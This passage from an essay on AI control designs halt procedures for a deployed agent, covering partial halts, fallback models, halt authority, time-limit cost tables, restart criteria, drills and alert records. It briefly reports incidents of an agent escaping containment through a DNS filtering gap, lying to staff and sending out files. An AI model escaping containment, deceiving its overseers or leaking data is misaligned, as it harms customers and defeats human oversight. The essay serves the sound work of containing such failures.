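The procedure should match each type of alert to the smallest halt that would contain the danger if the alert were true. If the agent has sent files to a strange address, switching off file transfers may be enough. If it has lied to staff about what it sent, they can no longer rely on anything it reports and should withdraw that version.

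Smaller halts cost less, so the break-even rule allows them lower triggers. But they depend on the company knowing how the agent is doing the harm. OpenAI's agent was supposed to be kept offline by its environment, but it reached the chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. Someone who switched off only the agent's web browser might have thought the danger was over. If the same kind of alert recurs during a partial halt, the halt was too small, and the procedure should call for the next larger one without another discussion.

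A *fallback model* takes over when the company withdraws the current version. It is usually an older version, like the one OpenAI restored after the GPT-4o update. That rollback took about a day, which is too long if an agent is leaking files. The company needs a fallback that is already running, with enough computing power to serve all its customers.

The fallback must also be free of the suspected fault. If the company trained both versions on the same flawed tasks, the fallback may have the same fault. An older model may also lack safeguards that the company has since added, or may not work properly with customers' software. Sending a small share of ordinary work to the fallback all year would reveal many of these problems early. Otherwise, the company might discover them only during a halt, when customers' jobs fail or the same alert goes off again. Staff might also delay a halt because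 they don't trust the fallback.

### Who may stop the service

Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, three teams receive an alert and are expected to pause the activity. Each team could then wait for another to act, as the people on Deepwater Horizon may have done. The accounting company would do better to name one person on each shift who must order the halt when the time runs out. Other staff should be free to order it sooner. The person on duty should not need to phone an executive first, and should not be able to extend the deadline alone.

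A veto suits a planned decision, such as whether to release a new version, because the reviewers have time to read the evidence. One worried reviewer can overrule any number of confident ones. A veto is also stronger than a recommendation, which leadership can reject under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It is much less useful when a problem appears overnight, because the reviewers are asleep and the system keeps running unless somebody stops it.

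The choice of reviewers also matters, because a head of research may want the run to go ahead as much as the training team does. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that OpenAI's guidelines would make the senior leaders in charge of a run answerable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. That gives leaders a reason to take safety seriously, but if performance reviews reward having few incidents, they also have a reason to call an alert harmless.

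If halt authority exists only on paper, halts will come later and later after the deadline, or the log will contain calls to senior managers just before each halt. Halts may also become rare on night shifts even though alerts are not. A year without a veto is harder to interpret, because the reviewers may have received only sound proposals. It is more worrying if colleagues raised serious objections that year and every run still went ahead.

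People with halt authority also need a switch that works. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI can stop the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an order. The stop acts on the shared system that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher has not built an off switch into a program. If the control system fails, frontier research models also stop, so the default here is again to halt. A company with paying customers might prefer to switch them to the fallback, because otherwise a minor technical fault could cut all of them off.

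### How long to wait

In an example with invented figures, the accounting company gets 40 priority alerts a month. Staff clear 90% of them within 30 minutes, which leaves 4. Each of those causes a two-hour halt, and the company loses $50,000 an hour while the service is down. The halts cost 4 × 2 × $50,000 = $400,000 a month.

The time limit changes this figure because staff clear more alerts when they have longer. But the agent keeps running while they check, so a longer limit can also mean more harm. Suppose one alert every ten months is real, staff never wrongly dismiss it, and the harm lasts from the alert until the halt. If the agent does $10 million of harm an hour, a 30-minute wait costs $5 million every ten months, or $500,000 a month on average. The last two columns add the expected harm to the cost of the halts.

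| Time limit | Alerts cleared in time | Halts a month | Cost of halts | Total if harm is $2 million an hour | Total if harm is $10 million an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 30 | 10 | $1,000,000 | $1,050,000 | $1,250,000 |
| 30 minutes | 36 | 4 | $400,000 | $500,000 | $900,000 |
| 1 hour | 38 | 2 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1,200,000 |
| 2 hours | 39 | 1 | $100,000 | $500,000 | $2,100,000 |

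A manager who looked only at the cost of halts would choose the two-hour limit. When harm is counted too, the best of these limits is an hour for slow harm, 30 minutes for faster harm, and 15 minutes for harm of $40 million an hour. Thirty minutes is therefore a reasonable limit for some dangers but not the best for all of them, and a company could set different limits for different types of alert.

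The table is also based on every halt lasting two hours. If the company restarted the service as soon as staff cleared the alert, shorter limits would be much cheaper. Cutting the limit from 30 minutes to 15 would start four halts 15 minutes earlier and add six that last at most 15 minutes each. That would cost at most 10 × 0.25 × $50,000 = $125,000 a month, instead of the $600,000 in the table. With harm of $10 million an hour, the shorter limit would save $250,000, so a quick restart can justify it.

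Harm may not build up evenly, however. If an agent can copy a customer's files in ten minutes, a halt after 15 or 30 minutes comes too late. The company could switch off file transfers as soon as the alert sounds and then investigate. Suppose transfers earn $5,000 an hour and staff take ten minutes on average to clear each of the 36 harmless alerts. Transfers would be off for about six hours a month during those checks and for another two hours before the four full halts. This would cost about $40,000 a month and protect the files while staff investigate.

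The deadline may affect how staff judge alerts. If they know a halt will follow at 30 minutes, they have a reason to find the alert harmless at 29. The company can check for this by plotting how long staff take to clear alerts. If 12 of the 36 cleared alerts were cleared in the last two minutes, staff may be trying to avoid halts, or they may simply be working to the deadline. Someone outside the product team should re-examine those 12 alerts and a similar number of early ones. If more of the late decisions were wrong, staff are probably clearing alerts to avoid halts.

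Extending the deadline can defeat the rule in the same way. The procedure could allow one extension, but only for a named check that will finish at a stated time, and only during a partial halt. If the company extends the deadline for most alerts, it has in effect chosen a longer limit without weighing the consequences.

### When to start again

A false alarm and a real fault need different restart criteria. After a false alarm, the service can restart as soon as staff have the evidence that would have cleared the alert if it had arrived in time. After a real fault, the company has to fix the fault, not just explain it, and show that the fix works.

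After the September breakout, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that before resuming, OpenAI had to validate its fixes and finish further test attacks on its own defences. It would not resume training the model involved and planned a fresh run instead. According to 日本時事新聞, it also added blocks in two independent layers. These measures are easier to check than the "more evidence of alignment" that OpenAI wanted before its largest planned run.

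Another possible test is to replay past failures. Before one redeployment, OpenAI reran a small set of situations from internal use in which a model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

The accounting company could use the same method, but it should write down the pass mark before seeing the results. Otherwise staff could find reasons to dismiss any failures that got through as minor. The company might require the safeguards to stop every serious failure, both in the old cases and in new ones that the engineers have not seen. Passing only the old cases would show that the company had fixed the faults it already knew about, but the agent might still find another way to send out the same files.

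Someone other than the head of the product should confirm that the service has met the restart criterion, because pressure to restart grows with every hour of lost income. If the company changes the criterion during a halt, it should log who asked for the change and why. A second halt for the same cause soon after a restart suggests that the criterion was too easy to meet. If a halt drags on and nobody can name the missing evidence, the criterion was probably too vague.

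### Drills and the record of alerts without a halt

In September, OpenAI's automatic stop failed when staff needed it. A drill that only talks people through the steps would not find such a fault. The accounting company should regularly start a copy of the agent in a test environment, trigger an alert and check that everything stops. It should also rehearse on the live service by moving a small group of customers to the fallback. Even a full ten-minute halt would cost only about $8,300, less than a tenth of the cost of an ordinary two-hour halt.

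Staff need practice with doubtful cases. Drill organisers could slip invented alerts, some of them harmless, into the ordinary queue on a night shift, with a senior colleague ready to explain them away. If staff handle the invented alerts much faster or more strictly than real ones, they have probably learned to spot the drills, and the results are weak evidence of how they would handle a real alert. The organisers should measure the time from the alert to the agent's last action, not to the order to halt.

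OpenAI's guidelines call for tamper-proof records of what agents do in training, tests and internal use. A halt procedure also needs a record of what people decided. For each priority alert, the accounting company should note when it arrived, who cleared it, when, and on what evidence. Records of the 36 alerts that did not lead to a halt matter more than records of the four that did, because without them a wrong decision to continue can go unnoticed.

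An outside reviewer could re-examine all 36 decisions each month. One month without a mistake would be only weak reassurance, because even if 8% of such decisions were wrong, about one month in 20 would have no mistakes. A year without a mistake, covering 432 decisions, would be about as unlikely if 0.7% were wrong. These calculations assume that the reviewer notices every mistake, so the company should sometimes include a decision it knows is wrong to test the reviewer. A record full of identical one-line reasons, or one with alerts missing, would also be a warning sign.

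OpenAI has taken some steps in this direction. When it releases its most capable models, it reviews the alerts raised while its staff were using them. 日本時事新聞 reports that any employee can propose an incident for publication, and that an internal safety group settles disagreements. OpenAI also says it investigates failed safeguards even if they caused no harm. But an alert that somebody wrongly dismissed may never count as an incident, so employees might not know there was anything to propose. A company could address this by publishing how many priority alerts there were, how many it cleared, and how many of those clearances a reviewer later overturned.

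### Where other fields are a poor guide

Halting an AI service can harm the people who rely on it. If a hospital uses an AI model to check prescriptions, a sudden halt may leave it with too few pharmacists to do the work by hand. This makes a halt more like a power shut-off, where customers also bear much of the harm, than an aborted landing, which makes passengers late. The company should ask customers with critical uses to keep a manual procedure ready, and it could move them to the fallback first. It should be wary of exempting them from halts altogether. PG&E's shut-off programme exempted the line that started the Camp Fire, and a long list of exempt customers could leave a dangerous model running where it can do the most damage.

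Competition also matters more when halting an AI system than in an aircraft's go-around, because an AI company's customers can switch to a competitor during a long halt and may not come back. This is probably a small problem for a two-hour halt, so competition is a poor excuse for ignoring a 30-minute deadline. It is a much stronger objection to a halt of several months. OpenAI has said it will work with other developers on shared standards and wants compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Until such standards exist, rules for short halts will be the easiest for a company to follow.

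Airlines can estimate how often an unstable approach goes wrong from hundreds of thousands of recorded flights. AI companies have few serious accidents to learn from, and they replace their models so often that last year's error rate may not apply to this year's model. OpenAI acknowledges in its September guidelines that developers will struggle to match the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The best time limit in the example depended on a rate of one real alert in ten months, which would be largely a guess at a real company. Drills and reviewed alerts can improve that guess, though they reveal more about small failures than about catastrophes. The company should revisit its limits after every major model change, and keep the old limits until someone has evidence for looser ones.

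A halt may also leave some of the danger in place. An accounting agent may have started programs on a customer's computers that keep running after the model stops, and its output may have gone into other models. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for a way to trace everything a misbehaving model has been used for, such as producing training data or grading other models, so that staff can undo the effects. The halt procedure needs a similar list of what the agent has started, changed or passed on, and somebody with the authority to clean it up.

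The company can stop only the copies of the model that it controls. A contract could oblige customers who run the model on their own computers to stop it on request, and the company should include them in its drills to find out how long they take. It has no such power over a thief, or over anyone who has downloaded weights that it published freely. Because the company can't reliably halt a model after publishing its weights, it should accept much less doubt about the model's safety before publication than it would for a model it could still switch off.
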